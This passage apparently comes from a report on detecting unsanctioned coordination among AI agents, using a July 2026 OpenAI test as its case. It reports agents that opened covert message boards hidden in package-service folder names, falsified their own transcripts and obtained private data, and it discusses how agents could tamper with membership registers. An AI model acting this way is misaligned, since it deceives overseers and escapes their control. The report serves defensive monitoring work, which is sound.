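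False records are harder to detect. An agent that controls the register could delete its own entry or put another agent's name in the recruiter field. Some of the July agents falsified parts of their own transcripts by running one command while appearing to run another. The software that writes the register therefore has to run where the agents can't change it, and operators should verify any account an agent gives of its own joining.

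Because of these limits, membership changes are more useful for choosing which transcripts to read first than for judging whether a group is safe. A company with 1,000 groups can't read everything they write, but it could read the transcripts of the few whose membership changed unexpectedly, plus a random sample of the rest.

### What the July 2026 group would have shown

Most of the seven measures would have shown nothing unusual about the July group, because OpenAI's researchers had started every agent. Each had a known origin, a depth of zero and no children, and none was an orphan or missing from the register. The join rate would have jumped on July 8, 10 and 11, but only because OpenAI launched more agents on those days.

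A record of which agents used the board would have been useful. But an improvised board has no convener to report arrivals, so ASP's floor change messages would not have appeared unless the agents chose to send them. Someone would have had to reconstruct the joins from the logs of the package service, where the agents communicated by writing messages in the names of folders they created.

OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, so the first exchange between two agents was already a violation, and a monitor would not have needed a statistical baseline to detect it. A monitor that recognised the violation on the board's first evening could have raised an alarm more than two days before an agent first obtained private data from a Hugging Face server.

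Recognising it would have taken more than counting visitors, because all the agents had a legitimate reason to use the package service. A monitor would have had to distinguish installing software from reading a folder that another agent had created. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads also shared one credential for the service, so it would have been difficult to tell from the credential alone how many agents were involved. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, shortly before the main board began.

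Wijk and colleagues found that agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, though they used it much less. A monitor would therefore have needed to look beyond the main board for any place where one agent could read what another had written.

Departures might have provided a second warning. On July 9, for example, seven members of the board stopped within five minutes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably only someone who already knew which agents belonged to the group would have noticed seven of them stopping.

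Even a correct alarm needs a response that staff are willing to use. The on-call staff who traced the June 27 alert to a board decided that the test did not need to stop. A company could agree in advance on a milder first step, such as blocking new joins while someone investigates. In July, even that would have disrupted the test. The minimal permissions needed to install software also let the agents create folders, so OpenAI might have had to suspend installations as well.
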